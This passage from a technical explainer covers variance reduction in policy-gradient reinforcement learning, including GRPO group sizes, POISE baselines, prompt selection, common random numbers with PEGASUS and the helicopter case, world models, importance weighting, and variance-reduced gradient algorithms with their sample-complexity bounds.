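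GRPO can't use m = 1, because a single answer has no group to supply its baseline. Gong, Ye and colleagues (2026), in *U-Statistics-Powered LLM Reasoning*, include the noise of the group baseline, refining a result from *Demystifying Group Relative Policy Optimization* (2026). In the notation used here, the average squared error for leave-one-out baselines is

(mc₁ + c₂ + c₃/(m − 1)) / B

The terms with c₁ and c₂ are the between-prompt and within-prompt parts of Choi and colleagues' formula, added up over all parameters, and the c₃ term is the noise of the baseline. Setting the derivative with respect to m to zero gives a best group size of 1 + √(c₃/c₁). Gong and colleagues measured this ratio partway through training on five sets of problems, using only the last layers of each model:

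| Problems | c₃/c₁ | Best group size |
|---|---|---|
| Converting between number bases | 7 | 4 |
| Decimal arithmetic | 28 | 6 |
| Prime factorisation | 41 | 7 |
| GSM8K (school mathematics) | 291 | 18 |
| DAPO-Math (harder mathematics) | 507 | 24 |

On the two mathematics sets, prompts have such similar gradients that using more of them hardly helps. With a perfect baseline, going from m = 1 to m = 8 would raise the squared error by about 2% on GSM8K, compared with 82% on number bases. With group baselines on GSM8K, groups of eight come within about 4% of the best result, while pairs have 73% more error. The advantage of using many prompts therefore depends on how varied they are, which fits Choi and colleagues' finding that the gap is wider with mixed domains.

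Gong and colleagues also re-estimated the best group size during training, which made training take 7% to 10% longer. An 8-billion-parameter model trained this way averaged 45.1% on ten mathematics tests, compared with 40.8% to 44.5% for five fixed sizes. Among the fixed sizes, larger groups were not consistently better. Groups of 64 did best, but groups of 32 did worse than groups of eight. Differences of this size may be largely due to chance.

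Choi and colleagues' own method, POISE, is meant to provide a good baseline without large groups. While a language model writes an answer, its internal activations contain information about how likely the answer is to succeed. POISE fits a linear regression that predicts the prompt's expected reward from the activations at the end of the prompt and at the end of the reasoning, and from how uncertain the model was about each word. Refitting the regression after every update takes negligible computation.

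A baseline predicted from an answer's own activations depends on that answer, so it would bias the gradient. POISE therefore generates two answers per prompt and predicts each one's baseline from the other's activations. In a test on mathematics, POISE raised the average score from 25.8% to 50.1%, while a version that used each answer's own activations reached 40.7%. PPO with a full-sized critic reached 49.3%.

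The main experiments trained two models on six domains, including mathematics, code and logic, with the same computing budget for each method. These are the averages over the full set of tests:

| Method | Answers per prompt | Qwen3-4B | OLMo-3-7B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before training | – | 50.2% | 34.8% |
| RLOO | 2 | 56.4% | 48.3% |
| DAPO | 8 | 56.8% | 48.0% |
| POISE | 2 | 58.1% | 49.9% |

RLOO with two answers per prompt did about as well as DAPO with eight, although RLOO's baseline is a single reward of 0 or 1. The wider range of prompts apparently made up for the poor baseline. POISE keeps the wider range of prompts and improves the baseline, which adds another one to two percentage points.

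### Concentrating answers on uncertain prompts

Several other methods from 2026 sample more answers for prompts that the model solves about half the time. These prompts have the highest reward variance, p(1 − p), but that variance comes from differences between the model's own answers, which learning can change. Variance from an outside source, such as a gust of wind, has nothing to do with θ.

The gradient of a prompt's success rate is

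∇p = p(1 − p) × (average score of right answers − average score of wrong answers)

If the difference in brackets and the typical length of the scores are similar across prompts, the squared gradient is proportional to the square of p(1 − p) and the variance of a single-answer estimate is proportional to p(1 − p), so the number of answers needed for a given relative precision is inversely proportional to p(1 − p). A prompt with a success rate of 10% or 90% needs 2.8 times as many answers as one at 50%, and a prompt at 1% needs 25 times as many.

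High reward variance does not guarantee a signal, though. If a faulty grader marked answers at random, the rewards could have the greatest possible variance, but right and wrong answers would earn the same reward on average. Jiang, Liu and Mirzasoleiman (2026), in *Learning as Reasoning Unfolds*, prove that the length of a prompt's GRPO gradient is at most proportional to the standard deviation of its rewards. This bound is a reason to exclude prompts with little variance, but it does not show that the others are useful.

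The VIGOR method starts by sampling a few answers to every prompt in the batch. It then repeatedly keeps the prompts with the highest reward variance and samples more answers to them, until the budget runs out. To reach the same accuracy as VIGOR, GRPO needed up to 2.3 times as many answers on mathematics and 1.49 times as many on programming.

*Spend Your Rollouts Where It Counts* (Kim, Yang and colleagues, 2026) splits each update into two stages. In the largest setting, the model first gives 32 pilot answers to each of 384 prompts. The program keeps up to 128 prompts with success rates between 12.5% and 75%, and the model answers each of these another 96 times. The range includes more hard prompts than easy ones because prompts get easier as the model learns. Each update uses 24,576 answers, 50% more than plain GRPO, but training needs far fewer updates. A 1.5-billion-parameter model reached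 GRPO's best accuracy after 10.6 million answers, compared with 16.0 million for GRPO and 42.0 million for DAPO.

Across four model sizes, using a pilot to pick prompts was 1.5 to 1.9 times as efficient as GRPO when the sampling budget was large. With 16 answers per prompt, eight of them in the pilot, it was 1 to 1.4 times as efficient. A small pilot often picks the wrong prompts, because a success rate near 50% estimated from eight answers has a standard error of about 18 percentage points.

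LEEPS (Liang, Zhou and colleagues, 2026) chooses prompts before generating any answers. It favours prompts whose success rate p gave a high p(1 − p) in their latest group of answers. For prompts that are new or whose latest group was unanimous, it estimates p from prompts that produce similar internal activations in the model. A 7-billion-parameter model trained with LEEPS averaged 47.5% on six mathematics tests after 369,000 answers. GRPO reached 45.2% with the same number of answers, and DAPO's method of discarding unanimous groups reached 45.6% with 768,000.

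Choi and colleagues' formula assumes that the program draws prompts at random and treats them alike, so these results don't contradict it. Choosing prompts by their outcomes changes Σw, Σb and the average gradient. Unless the program corrects for the selection, it no longer follows the gradient of average success over the whole collection. Selection can also narrow the range of problems the model practises on. Liang and colleagues found that DPS, an earlier method that predicts which prompts will be informative, kept returning to a small subset and left potentially useful problems unused. LEEPS therefore reserves part of each batch for prompts whose usefulness is still uncertain.

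## Why is the comparison so much easier in a simulator?

A simulator can replay the same luck for every policy, so most of the luck cancels when we subtract one return from another. A baseline can't remove this noise. The gusts and slips in a simulated trial come from a random number generator, a program that produces the same sequence whenever it starts from the same number, called the *seed*. Giving two policies the same sequence is called using *common random numbers*. *Luck Is Not Skill* (2026) traces the technique to 1953.

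### How many trials shared luck saves

Let ρ be the correlation between the returns of two policies that face the same random numbers. It is 1 if the returns rise and fall exactly together and 0 if they are unrelated. If both returns have variance σ², their difference has variance σ² + σ² − 2ρσ², because the shared part of the variation drops out. Averaging over n pairs of trials gives

variance of the difference = 2σ²(1 − ρ)/n

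With ρ = 0, this is the formula for independent trials. In the earlier example, with expected returns of 500 and 501 and a standard deviation of 50, the number of trials per policy needed to pick the better one with 95% confidence depends on the correlation as follows:

| Correlation ρ | Trials of each policy |
|---|---|
| −0.5 | 20,300 |
| 0 | 13,500 |
| 0.5 | 6,800 |
| 0.9 | 1,350 |
| 0.99 | 135 |

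The correlation reduces uncertainty only in the difference between the two policies' average returns. After 135 trials with ρ = 0.99, each average is still uncertain by about 4.3 points, but the difference is uncertain by only 0.6.

*When Does Pairing Seeds Reduce Variance?* (2025) points out that paired runs are as good as independent ones if the correlation is zero. Pairing does harm only when the correlation is negative, for example if a gust from the left helps one policy and hinders the other. *DC-Ada* (2026), which uses common random numbers to tune the sensors of robot teams, notes that the correlation is typically positive when the two policies differ only slightly and their trials stay similar.

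Two policies can still get different luck when they use the same seed. *Realizing Common Random Numbers* (2026) uses simulated epidemics to explain why. If one policy causes an additional infection, the simulator draws extra random numbers for that person's incubation and recovery. Every later event then gets a number that belonged to a different event in the other run, and the correlation between the runs drops. Calculating each random number from a label for its event, such as "person 12, recovery time", instead of taking the next number in the sequence, fixes this.

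### Finite differences with a small h

A small test distance h makes a finite difference noisy when the trials are independent. Under common random numbers, the noise shrinks along with the gap in value. Write R(θ, ξ) for the return of policy θ when the random events are ξ. If R changes smoothly with θ while ξ stays fixed, then for small h

(R(θ + h, ξ) − R(θ − h, ξ)) / 2h ≈ the slope of R at θ, given ξ

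The right-hand side does not contain h. Its variance is how much the slope varies from one set of random events to another. We can therefore make h tiny, which removes the bias, and the error again falls in proportion to one over the square root of the number of trials.

In the stride example, where the true slope was 4, the typical error with h = 0.1 cm and 25 independent walks on each side was 14.1. Suppose instead that a simulator repeats the same random events on both sides, and that the slope varies between sets of random events with a standard deviation of 2. The typical error from 25 pairs of walks is then 2/√25 = 0.4 at any small h. At h = 0.1 cm, this means a correlation of 0.9992 between the results of the two walks in each pair. *A Min-Max Gradient Search Method for Constrained Simulation Optimization* (2026) finds that the variance stays below a fixed limit with common random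 numbers, but can become very large without them, even when a program changes all the parameters at once in a random direction.

The comparison is only this easy if the return changes smoothly with the policy's parameters. For example, a robot might face a random push, evenly distributed between 0 and 1. If the push is weaker than θ, the robot stays upright and earns 1. Otherwise it falls and earns 0. Its value is J(θ) = θ, which has a slope of 1. For any given push, however, the return is flat except for a single jump, so differentiating a single run gives a slope of zero. With h = 0.01, the two policies get the same result in 98% of pairs, and in the other 2% only one falls. The estimates average to the right slope, but the estimate from a single pair has a standard deviation of 7, which rises to 22 at h = 0.001.

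The variance here grows as 1/h, which is better than the 1/h² of independent trials but still forces a compromise between noise and bias. *Reliability Sensitivity with Response Gradient* (2025) gives 1/h as the typical rate for estimated probabilities, even with common random numbers, and attributes many spurious results to it. Power grid planners have the same problem when they estimate how much a little extra generating capacity reduces shortages. According to *A Gradient-Based Capacity Accreditation Framework in Resource Adequacy* (2026), a change too small to add or remove a single hour of shortage can produce a difference of exactly zero. Practitioners therefore usually use the smallest change with a clearly measurable effect.

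### PEGASUS

Ng and Jordan (2000), in *PEGASUS*, turned shared luck into a complete method for policy search. It requires a simulator that lets the user supply the random numbers. If an action leads to one situation with probability ⅓ and to another with probability ⅔, for instance, the simulator takes a number p between 0 and 1 and chooses the first situation when p is at most ⅓. Given p, nothing random remains. The method then works as follows:

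1. Draw m *scenarios*. Each consists of a starting situation and a list of random numbers, enough for every decision in the trial.
2. Store the scenarios and never change them.
3. To evaluate a policy, run it once in every scenario and average the m returns. The result, Ĵ(θ), is the same each time anyone calculates it.
4. Find the θ that maximises Ĵ, using any standard method for ordinary functions.

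The program stops each trial once discounting has made the remaining rewards negligible. With γ = 0.99 and rewards no larger than 1, stopping after about 530 decisions introduces an error of less than 0.5 in values that can reach 100.

Fixing the scenarios protects the search from a trap. With fresh random numbers for every evaluation, each policy gets its own luck, and a search that tries enough policies will eventually find one that merely looks good. Ng and colleagues note that no number of trials per evaluation prevents this if the set of policies is infinite. With fixed scenarios, Ng and Jordan could prove a *uniform* guarantee: with probability at least 1 − δ, Ĵ(θ) is within ε of J(θ) for all policies in the class at once. The policy θ̂ that maximises Ĵ then falls short of the best policy θ* by at most 2ε, because

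J(θ̂) ≥ Ĵ(θ̂) − ε ≥ Ĵ(θ*) − ε ≥ J(θ*) − 2ε

When there are two possible actions, the number of scenarios required is at most a polynomial in four quantities: the largest reward divided by ε, the logarithm of 1/δ, the effective horizon 1/(1 − γ), and a measure of how varied the policies are. This bound doesn't depend on the number of possible situations. An earlier method by Kearns, Mansour and Ng needed exponentially more simulation as the horizon grew, because it built a tree containing every action at every decision. Two actions and 100 decisions give about 10³⁰ branches, whereas a PEGASUS scenario is a list of 100 random numbers. The theorem doesn't specify the polynomial, so an engineer can't use it to calculate how many scenarios to use.

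With infinitely many actions, the guarantee also needs conditions on the simulator, such as limits on how sharply the next situation and the reward can change. Ng and Jordan show why with an extreme example. Every action leads to +1 or −1 with equal probability, but the random number determines the outcome differently for each action. For any finite set of scenarios, some action gets +1 in all of them, so its estimated value is 1 even though its true value is 0.

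In practice, only 30 scenarios of 500 decisions each were enough when Ng and Jordan tested PEGASUS on a simulated bicycle that had to reach a goal 1 km away. They repeated the search ten times and tested each resulting policy on 50 new rides. The longest of these 500 rides was about 1.07 km. Earlier researchers using the same simulator had reported winding rides of about 7 km.

### The helicopter

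In 2003, Ng and colleagues used PEGASUS to fly a Yamaha R-50, a helicopter 3.6 m long that cost about $70,000. Its blade tips move at a considerable fraction of the speed of sound, so the researchers wanted to be reasonably sure of a policy before trying it in the air. The policy runs fifty times a second. Each time, it receives twelve numbers describing the helicopter's position, orientation and motion, and sets four controls.

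A human pilot first flew the helicopter for several minutes while a computer recorded its motion and the pilot's commands. The team used 339 seconds of this flight to fit a model and kept another 140 seconds to check it. The model predicts how each variable will change in the next fiftieth of a second, based mostly on recorded moments that resemble the present one. It then adds random noise to reflect the uncertainty in its predictions. The team built in what they already knew, such as gravity and the fact that a helicopter handles the same way whether it faces north or east, so they had less to estimate from the data.

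They also checked predictions further ahead, because small errors can build up. The real disturbances might also be related from one moment to the next. Fifty equal pushes in a second from a steady gust add up to about seven times as much as fifty independent pushes, which partly cancel. A model that treated related disturbances as independent would therefore make flying look much safer than it is. To test for this, the team checked that the real helicopter rarely strayed outside the model's predicted range of error.

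The hovering policy was a small neural network with hand-chosen connections. Its reward penalised distance from the target, speed and abrupt use of the controls, and subtracted 50,000 points for a simulated crash. To evaluate a policy, the program ran it in 30 scenarios of 35 seconds each, or 17.5 minutes of simulated flight. At that rate, a single update using central differences for just ten weights would have taken nearly six hours of flight on the real machine.

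The team tried gradient ascent with finite differences and a random search that kept any change that raised Ĵ. Both worked well, but the search failed to find any reasonable controller when the random numbers were not fixed. Fixed scenarios also let the program check after each step that Ĵ had really increased, and try a shorter step if it hadn't. The slopes were still unstable at times, partly because a tiny change in a weight could cause a crash in one of the 30 scenarios, and the crash penalty could then lower Ĵ by up to about 1,700 points.

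On its first real flight, the learned policy kept the helicopter stable. It also hovered more steadily than a pilot whom Yamaha had trained and licensed for this model. After further training in simulation, the helicopter flew three manoeuvres from the most difficult class of a model-helicopter competition.

An earlier controller for the same helicopter, designed with a different method, had flown in simulation but not in reality. Common random numbers don't correct errors in the simulator. If the real slope of the return with respect to a parameter is 4 and the simulator's is −1, reusing the same random numbers only makes it quicker to find the −1. One precaution is to optimise the average return over many plausible models, for example by using a different one in each scenario. *Autonomous Helicopter Control using Reinforcement Learning Policy Search Methods* (Bagnell and Schneider, 2001),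 which also reports flying a real helicopter, cites earlier work in which accounting for model uncertainty led to safer and more robust controllers.

### Overfitting and chaos

A policy can also adapt too closely to the fixed scenarios. If all 30 contain a gust from the left early in the flight, the search may find a policy that leans left at the start. *Black-Box Policy Optimization* warns that fixing the seed can drive the parameters towards regions where the estimate is poor. Running the final policy on fresh scenarios reveals the problem but requires some additional simulation.

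In *Direct Policy Search Using Paired Statistical Tests*, Strens and Moore (2001) looked for ways to avoid overfitting. They compared PEGASUS with other paired methods on two simulated problems: a car that has to rock back and forth to get out of a valley, and a difficult chase between a pursuer and an evader. Changing the scenarios during learning could produce policies that did better in new situations, and it keeps most of the benefit of shared luck as long as the policies in each comparison face the same scenarios. Their longer paper, *Policy Search using Paired Comparisons* (2002), adds that learning was faster when the program adjusted the number of trials for each comparison.

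Shared random numbers also stop helping in *chaotic* systems, where tiny differences grow exponentially. If the difference between two runs doubles every ten decisions, a change of one millionth reaches full size after 200 decisions. After that, the two runs are almost as unrelated as if they had used different random numbers. Making the change a thousand times smaller delays this by only 100 decisions. The return may still be a smooth function of θ, but its slopes are so steep and vary so much between scenarios that their average is useless. Shorter trials help if a critic can estimate the rest of the return.

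### Matching conditions in the real world

Ng and Jordan point out that their method needs a simulator whose random numbers can be replaced, and that a physical system doesn't readily provide this, even if it can start from any chosen situation. An experimenter can't replay a gust of wind, for example, but can still match some of the conditions. To compare two gaits, the experimenter can run them one after the other on the same robot and strip of carpet, at nearly the same battery charge, and vary which goes first.

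The correlation ρ is then the share of the variance that comes from the matched conditions, provided that they affect both gaits equally. If they account for half of the variance, ρ is 0.5 and the comparison needs half as many trials. For ρ to reach 0.99, they would have to account for 99% of the variance, which is unlikely when feet slip at random.

A language model agent in a test environment is an intermediate case, because random events in the environment, such as tool failures, can often be replayed. *Luck Is Not Skill* studies groups of attempts at a task that share such events. It derives a condition under which sharing helps, and gives a counterexample showing that sharing doesn't always reduce variance. One possible drawback is that the whole group then experiences only one version of the events. If the events affect which action is best, adding attempts to the group doesn't average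 out this effect, just as sampling more answers per prompt doesn't average out the differences between prompts.

Simulated data can also reduce the noise in real data without replacing them. *Simulation-aided Reinforcement Learning with Control Variates* (2026) subtracts a weighted, simulator-based correction from the real results. However, it proves that no weight can bring the variance below the part caused by chance in the real system's responses, and only more real trials can reduce that part.

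### Learned world models

Ng and colleagues fitted their model once, before learning began. A *world model*, a neural network that predicts the consequences of actions, instead keeps improving as the robot gathers experience. *A Tutorial on World Models and Physical AI* (2026) describes *DayDreamer* (Wu, Escontrela and colleagues, 2022) as an early use of such a model on real robots. The robot acts and records what happens, the world model learns from the recordings, and the policy trains on trials that the model predicts. One graphics processor can run about 16,000 of these predicted trials at once.

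Reusing the same random numbers is especially useful in imagined trials. For robots with continuous actions, DayDreamer holds the random numbers of an imagined trial fixed and calculates the slope of its return by back-propagation through the model. This slope is the limit of a finite difference with common random numbers as h shrinks to zero. For discrete actions, which don't change smoothly, DayDreamer uses REINFORCE. Each imagined trial lasts only 16 decisions, so errors in the model have less time to build up, and a critic estimates the rewards after the trial ends.

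A four-legged robot using a world model trained without a simulator or any prior training. Starting on its back, it rolled over within five minutes, stood up about 20 minutes later and walked after about an hour. SAC, a standard method without a world model, learned only to roll over in the same time. These results come from a single training run. After 8 and 10 hours of training, two robot arms could move objects between bins at close to the speed of a human operator, while the comparison methods learned only to pick up an object and drop it in the same bin. A method without a world model did equally well on an easier task, steering a small wheeled robot to a goal.

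A learned model is most reliable in conditions like those in its training data. Wu and colleagues trained one of the arms after sunset. Its performance collapsed when morning sunlight fell across the scene, and the arm took about five hours to recover.

*WorldSample* (Xue, Xu and colleagues, 2026) used a world model to supplement physical trials. The program slightly alters a real sequence of a robot arm's movements, and the model generates the video that the arm's two cameras would have recorded, starting from the same real image. A second network classifies the simulated attempt as a success or failure. The comparison method, HIL-SERL, learned from physical trials alone. Both methods started from 20 human demonstrations, and in both a person could step in to correct the robot.

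| Task | Success, HIL-SERL | Success, WorldSample | Minutes, HIL-SERL | Minutes, WorldSample |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pressing a toaster button | 84% | 95% | 30 | 24 |
| Inserting a block | 63% | 95% | 60 | 30 |
| Picking out an object | 66% | 95% | 75 | 50 |
| Placing an object in a container | 55% | 84% | 110 | 100 |
| Moving a ring between pillars | 10% | 42% | 140 | 120 |
| Average | 56% | 82% | 83 | 64 |

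Time on the robot fell by 23% on average, and the number of training steps by 59%. The time saving was large for inserting a block and small for the two hardest tasks, where the main benefit was a higher success rate. WMPO, a method that trained the policy mainly on imagined trials from the same world model, had an average success rate of 69%. Its success rate was within five to six percentage points of WorldSample's on the toaster button and the container, but only 23% on the ring task. Xue and colleagues attribute the weakness of such methods on difficult tasks to the quality of the imagined trials.

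Imagined data needed careful handling even when it only supplemented real data. WorldSample limits it to 30% of the training data, uses less while the policy is still uncertain, and balances imagined successes against failures. Without all these controls, success at inserting a block fell from 95% to 86%, and training took 69 minutes instead of 30, which was longer than it took with no imagined data.

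The world model itself depended on physical trials. When trained only on human demonstrations, it predicted video poorly, scoring 10 decibels on a standard measure of image accuracy. Adding recordings of the robot's own attempts raised the score to 30. Demonstrations cover a narrow range of movements, and the model must also predict the mistakes and recoveries of a robot that is still learning. Xue and colleagues have so far applied the method to one task at a time, in a nearly unchanging scene.

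## Can old trials be used again?

Old trials remain useful as long as the policy has changed only a little since they took place. The record of a trial stays accurate when the parameters change, but the new policy would produce that trial more or less often than the old one did. A factor called an *importance weight* corrects for this difference. It keeps the estimate right on average, but if the two policies differ too much, it adds so much noise that the old trials are worthless.

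### Importance weights

Suppose we have trials of an old policy and want the value of a new one. Let p_old(τ) and p_new(τ) be the probabilities of a course of events τ under the two policies. Then

J(new) = Σ p_new(τ) R(τ) = Σ p_old(τ) × [p_new(τ)/p_old(τ)] × R(τ)

The right-hand side is an average over trials of the old policy, with each return multiplied by the weight ω(τ) = p_new(τ)/p_old(τ). For example, a trial that the new policy would produce twice as often as the old one counts double.

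Both probabilities contain the same unknown factors for the starting situation and the behaviour of the world. These cancel in the ratio, which leaves a product over the decisions in the trial:

ω(τ) = product of (probability of the action under the new policy ÷ probability under the old policy)

The program can therefore calculate the weight ω from the trial's record and the formulas of the two policies. The same weight can be used to estimate gradients. For each old trial, the program computes the REINFORCE or GPOMDP estimate with the new policy's scores and multiplies it by ω, then averages the results.

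In the game with rewards of 100 and 101, the old policy picks each action half the time, and the new one picks the second action 60% of the time. The weights are 0.4/0.5 = 0.8 for the first action and 0.6/0.5 = 1.2 for the second. The weighted rewards from old trials then average ½ × 0.8 × 100 + ½ × 1.2 × 101 = 100.6, which is the value of the new policy. This estimate doesn't require running the new policy, so weights can also help people judge a policy before using it.

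### How the weights fail

The average weight is always 1, but the variation around it compounds with the number of decisions. For a single choice in this game, the squared weight averages ½(0.8² + 1.2²) = 1.04. If a trial contains H such choices, its weight is the product of H independent factors, so the variance is

1.04^H − 1

The variance of the weight is 0.48 for ten decisions, 49.5 for 100 and about 330 million for 500. A trial with 250 actions of each kind has a weight of (0.8 × 1.2)²⁵⁰, or 0.00004. The weights average 1 almost entirely because of rare trials with enormous weights, and a thousand old trials will usually include too few of them. The estimated value is then far too low, even though the method is unbiased. To keep the variance below 1, the new policy can pick the second action up to 63% of the time in trials of ten decisions, but only up to 51.9% in trials of 500.

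*Sample Efficient Policy Gradient Methods with Recursive Variance Reduction* (Xu, Gao and Gu, 2019) uses a milder form of weighting. A reward depends only on the actions before it, so the method multiplies each reward only by the ratios up to that point. This helps with early rewards, but the last reward of a long trial is still multiplied by all the ratios.

With continuous actions, a single decision can be enough to make the variance infinite. Paczolay, Papini and colleagues (2026), in *Sample Complexity of Variance-Reduced Policy Gradient*, give the example of a Gaussian policy that keeps its preferred action and changes only its width. The average squared weight is the integral of p_new²/p_old over all actions. If x is the distance from the preferred action, the integrand is proportional to

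exp(−x²/w_new² + x²/(2w_old²))

The first term makes it shrink far from the centre, and the second makes it grow. Once w_new is at least √2 (about 1.41) times w_old, the integrand no longer shrinks and the integral is infinite. Below that limit, the variance of the weight is

w_old² / (w_new √(2w_old² − w_new²)) − 1

| New width ÷ old width | Variance, one decision | Variance, 100 decisions |
|---|---|---|
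| 1.1 | 0.023 | 8.5 |
| 1.2 | 0.11 | 47,000 |
| 1.3 | 0.38 | about 10¹⁴ |
| 1.4 | 2.6 | about 10⁵⁵ |
| √2 or more | infinite | infinite |

The square-root law requires a finite variance, so beyond this limit we can no longer use it to work out how many trials are enough. One huge weight can distort the average of a very large batch.

### Estimating only the change in the gradient

Successive policies in gradient ascent are close together, so weights work well between them. *Variance-reduced policy gradients* use this by starting with one accurate gradient estimate from many trials, then using a few trials per update to estimate how the gradient has changed.

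The new policy runs these trials, and the program calculates two gradient estimates from each record:

correction = (estimate for the new policy) − ω × (estimate for the old policy)

Here ω is the old policy's probability of the trial divided by the new policy's, because the trial came from the new policy. On average, the correction equals the change in the gradient. Both estimates contain the same actions and chance outcomes, so most of the noise cancels, as it does with common random numbers. This works without a simulator because the program evaluates both policies on the same real trial.

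Suppose the policy in the two-action game changes from picking the second action 60% of the time to picking it 62% of the time. When a trial contains the second action, the estimate for the new policy is 101 × 0.38 = 38.4 and the weighted estimate for the old one is (0.60/0.62) × 101 × 0.40 = 39.1, so the correction is 38.4 − 39.1 = −0.7. When a trial contains the first action, the correction is −62.0 − (−63.2) = 1.2. The correction has a standard deviation of 0.9, compared with 49 for a fresh gradient estimate.

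If the original estimate came from 160,000 trials, its error is about 0.12. A correction based on 100 trials has an error of 0.09, and the two combine to 0.15. A fresh estimate from 100 trials would have an error of 4.9.

A baseline would remove this noise more easily, but the correction also reduces noise that no baseline can remove. If luck adds noise with a standard deviation of 10 to each reward, that noise contributes 4.9 to the error of a fresh single-trial estimate and only 0.09 to the error of a single-trial correction.

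The technique comes from the training of models on large fixed datasets. SVRPG, which Papini and others published in 2018, applied it to policy gradients. It compares each new policy with the one at which the program made its last accurate estimate. Xu and colleagues instead compare each policy with the one immediately before it, which is closer, and add up the corrections. A later version, PAGE-PG, decides at random when to make a new accurate estimate:

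1. Run N trials with the starting policy and average their gradient estimates.
2. Move the parameters a short step along the current estimate.
3. With a small probability, such as 1/N, run N trials with the new policy and replace the estimate. Otherwise run one trial, or a few, and add the correction to the estimate.
4. Return to step 2.

With one trial per correction and a 1/N probability of replacing the running estimate, an update takes about two trials on average. The estimate has to be replaced occasionally because errors in the corrections add up. Some robot learners store past experience to train a critic, but this method can discard each trial after use because the running estimate retains its information.

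### Running the old policy again

Proofs for the earlier methods assumed that the variance of the weights stays below a common limit for all pairs of policies. Gaussian policies break this assumption when trials from a narrower policy are used to represent a wider one. The correction tends to do this because it uses trials of the new policy to represent the old one, and exploration usually narrows during learning.

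Paczolay and colleagues avoid the assumption by using *defensive importance sampling*, which the statisticians Art Owen and Yi Zhou described in 2000. The program still has the previous policy and can run it again. Before each correction trial, the DEF-PG algorithm tosses a coin and runs either the new policy or the previous one. The weights become

ω_new = p_new / (½p_new + ½p_old)  and  ω_old = p_old / (½p_new + ½p_old)

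Neither defensive weight can exceed 2, because the denominator includes half the trial's likelihood under each policy. If a trial is 1,000 times as likely under the old policy as under the new one, the ordinary weight is 1,000, while the defensive weights are 1.998 for the old policy and 0.002 for the new.

For the corrections to be accurate, the weights must approach 1 as the two policies approach each other, or the noise would not cancel. Limiting the weights to 2 does not ensure this. Paczolay and colleagues prove that the variance of the defensive weights is at most proportional to the squared distance between the two policies' parameters. They also show that choosing between the policies with a fair coin gives the lowest bound on the noise, although half of the correction trials then run a policy that the program has already replaced.

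The proof for DEF-PG still requires the scores to be bounded in length. Softmax policies usually satisfy this, but Gaussian policies generally do not, so the guarantee for the whole algorithm does not cover Gaussian policies, even though their defensive weights also stay below 2.

### Reaching a small gradient

Theorists compare methods by how the number of trials needed grows as the allowed error ε shrinks. A common goal is to find a policy whose gradient has length at most ε.

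REINFORCE needs on the order of ε⁻⁴ trials for this. As long as the gradient is longer than ε, a batch of about ν²/ε² trials brings the error down to the size of ε, where ν is again the typical error of a single-trial estimate. Each update then gains on the order of ε²/L, where L limits how fast the gradient changes. If the starting policy is Δ below the best one, there is room for about ΔL/ε² such updates. The product, apart from a constant factor, is

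ΔLν²/ε⁴

DEF-PG needs only about two trials per update. However, its corrections get noisier as the steps get longer, so the steps must shrink in proportion to ε. This raises the number of updates, and therefore of trials, to the order of ε⁻³. Halving ε thus takes 16 times as many trials with REINFORCE and eight times as many with DEF-PG. Xu and colleagues had already reached the ε⁻³ rate in 2019, but they relied on the unrealistic assumption about the weights.

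The guarantee for DEF-PG applies to a policy drawn at random from all those the run has visited, not specifically to the last one. A policy can also have a small gradient and still be bad. In the two-action game, the slope is 0.0099 whether the policy picks the better action 99% of the time or 1% of the time.

### Coming close to the best value

A more useful goal is to get within ε of J*, the highest value that any setting of the parameters achieves. Gradient methods can promise this only if the landscape has no bad places to get stuck. Cesani and colleagues use a condition called *weak gradient domination*:

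J* − J(θ) ≤ χ‖∇J(θ)‖ + ψ

The constants χ and ψ must be the same for all θ. Wherever the policy's value is more than ψ below the best value, J*, the gradient cannot be zero and must get steeper as the shortfall grows. Local peaks can therefore exist only within ψ of J*.

In the two-action game, where the policy picks the better action with probability p, the shortfall is 1 − p and the slope is p(1 − p), so the shortfall is 1/p times the slope. If p never falls below 1/4, the condition holds with χ = 4 and ψ = 0. If p can come arbitrarily close to zero, no χ is large enough. The Aibo search that ended at 186 mm/s, when 291 mm/s was possible, suggests a more serious violation. If it stopped at a local peak, where the slope is zero, ψ would have to be at least 105 mm/s, which is too large for the guarantee to be of much use.

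LVR-PG, the family of algorithms that Cesani and colleagues study, adds a forgetting rate μ to DEF-PG:

new estimate = g_new + (1 − μ) × (old estimate − g_old)

Here g_new and g_old are the weighted estimates for the two policies from the latest trials. This is the DEF-PG correction when μ = 0, and it uses only the latest trials when μ = 1. For values in between, old errors fade, so the program doesn't need large new batches. Under weak gradient domination, the last policy of an LVR-PG run is on average within ψ + ε of the best value after about ε⁻² trials, apart from logarithmic factors.

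| Goal | Method | Trials | Factor when ε is halved |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gradient no longer than ε | REINFORCE, GPOMDP | ε⁻⁴ | 16 |
| Gradient no longer than ε | DEF-PG | ε⁻³ | 8 |
| Within ε of the best value (plus ψ) | GPOMDP | ε⁻³ | about 8 |
| Within ε of the best value (plus ψ) | LVR-PG | ε⁻² | about 4 |

The rates for the two goals are not comparable, because ε is the size of the gradient for one and the gap from the best value for the other. A method that does well on one goal can also do poorly on the other. For example, N-PG-IGT, which reuses past gradients without importance weights, needs about ε⁻²·⁵ trials to approach the best value but about ε⁻³·⁵ to make the gradient small.

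### A limit for every algorithm

Cesani and colleagues also prove a lower bound. Even when weak gradient domination holds with ψ = 0, some tasks require a number of trials on the order of

R²/((1 − γ)²ε²)

where R is the largest reward for a single decision. Their proof amounts to the following problem. A machine earns R at every decision until it breaks down, and one of two actions makes a breakdown slightly less likely. Two versions of the task differ only in which action that is. A policy that favours the wrong action falls at least 4ε short of the best, so a successful algorithm has to find out which version it is dealing with. Breakdowns are almost equally frequent with both actions, so each trial provides little information.

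For R = 1 and γ = 0.99, values can reach 100. With ε = 0.1, the expression equals 1/(0.01² × 0.1²), or one million. But the proof multiplies this by a constant of 1/262,144, so it strictly guarantees only about four trials.

The actual difficulty of the two tasks lies between these numbers. For these values, the machine breaks down after 1.01% of decisions with one action and 0.88% with the other. Telling these rates apart with 95% confidence takes about 600 breakdowns, or about 1,200 trials, since roughly half of all trials contain a breakdown.

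The bound is most informative about how the amount of data needed grows. Halving ε quadruples the bound, and raising γ from 0.99 to 0.999 multiplies it by 100. In the worst case, no algorithm can avoid this growth, however it reuses its data, but many tasks are easier.

LVR-PG matches the bound's dependence on ε, apart from logarithmic factors, but not its dependence on the horizon. Its guarantee is proportional to χ³R²/((1 − γ)⁴ε²), which contains an extra factor of 10,000 at γ = 0.99.

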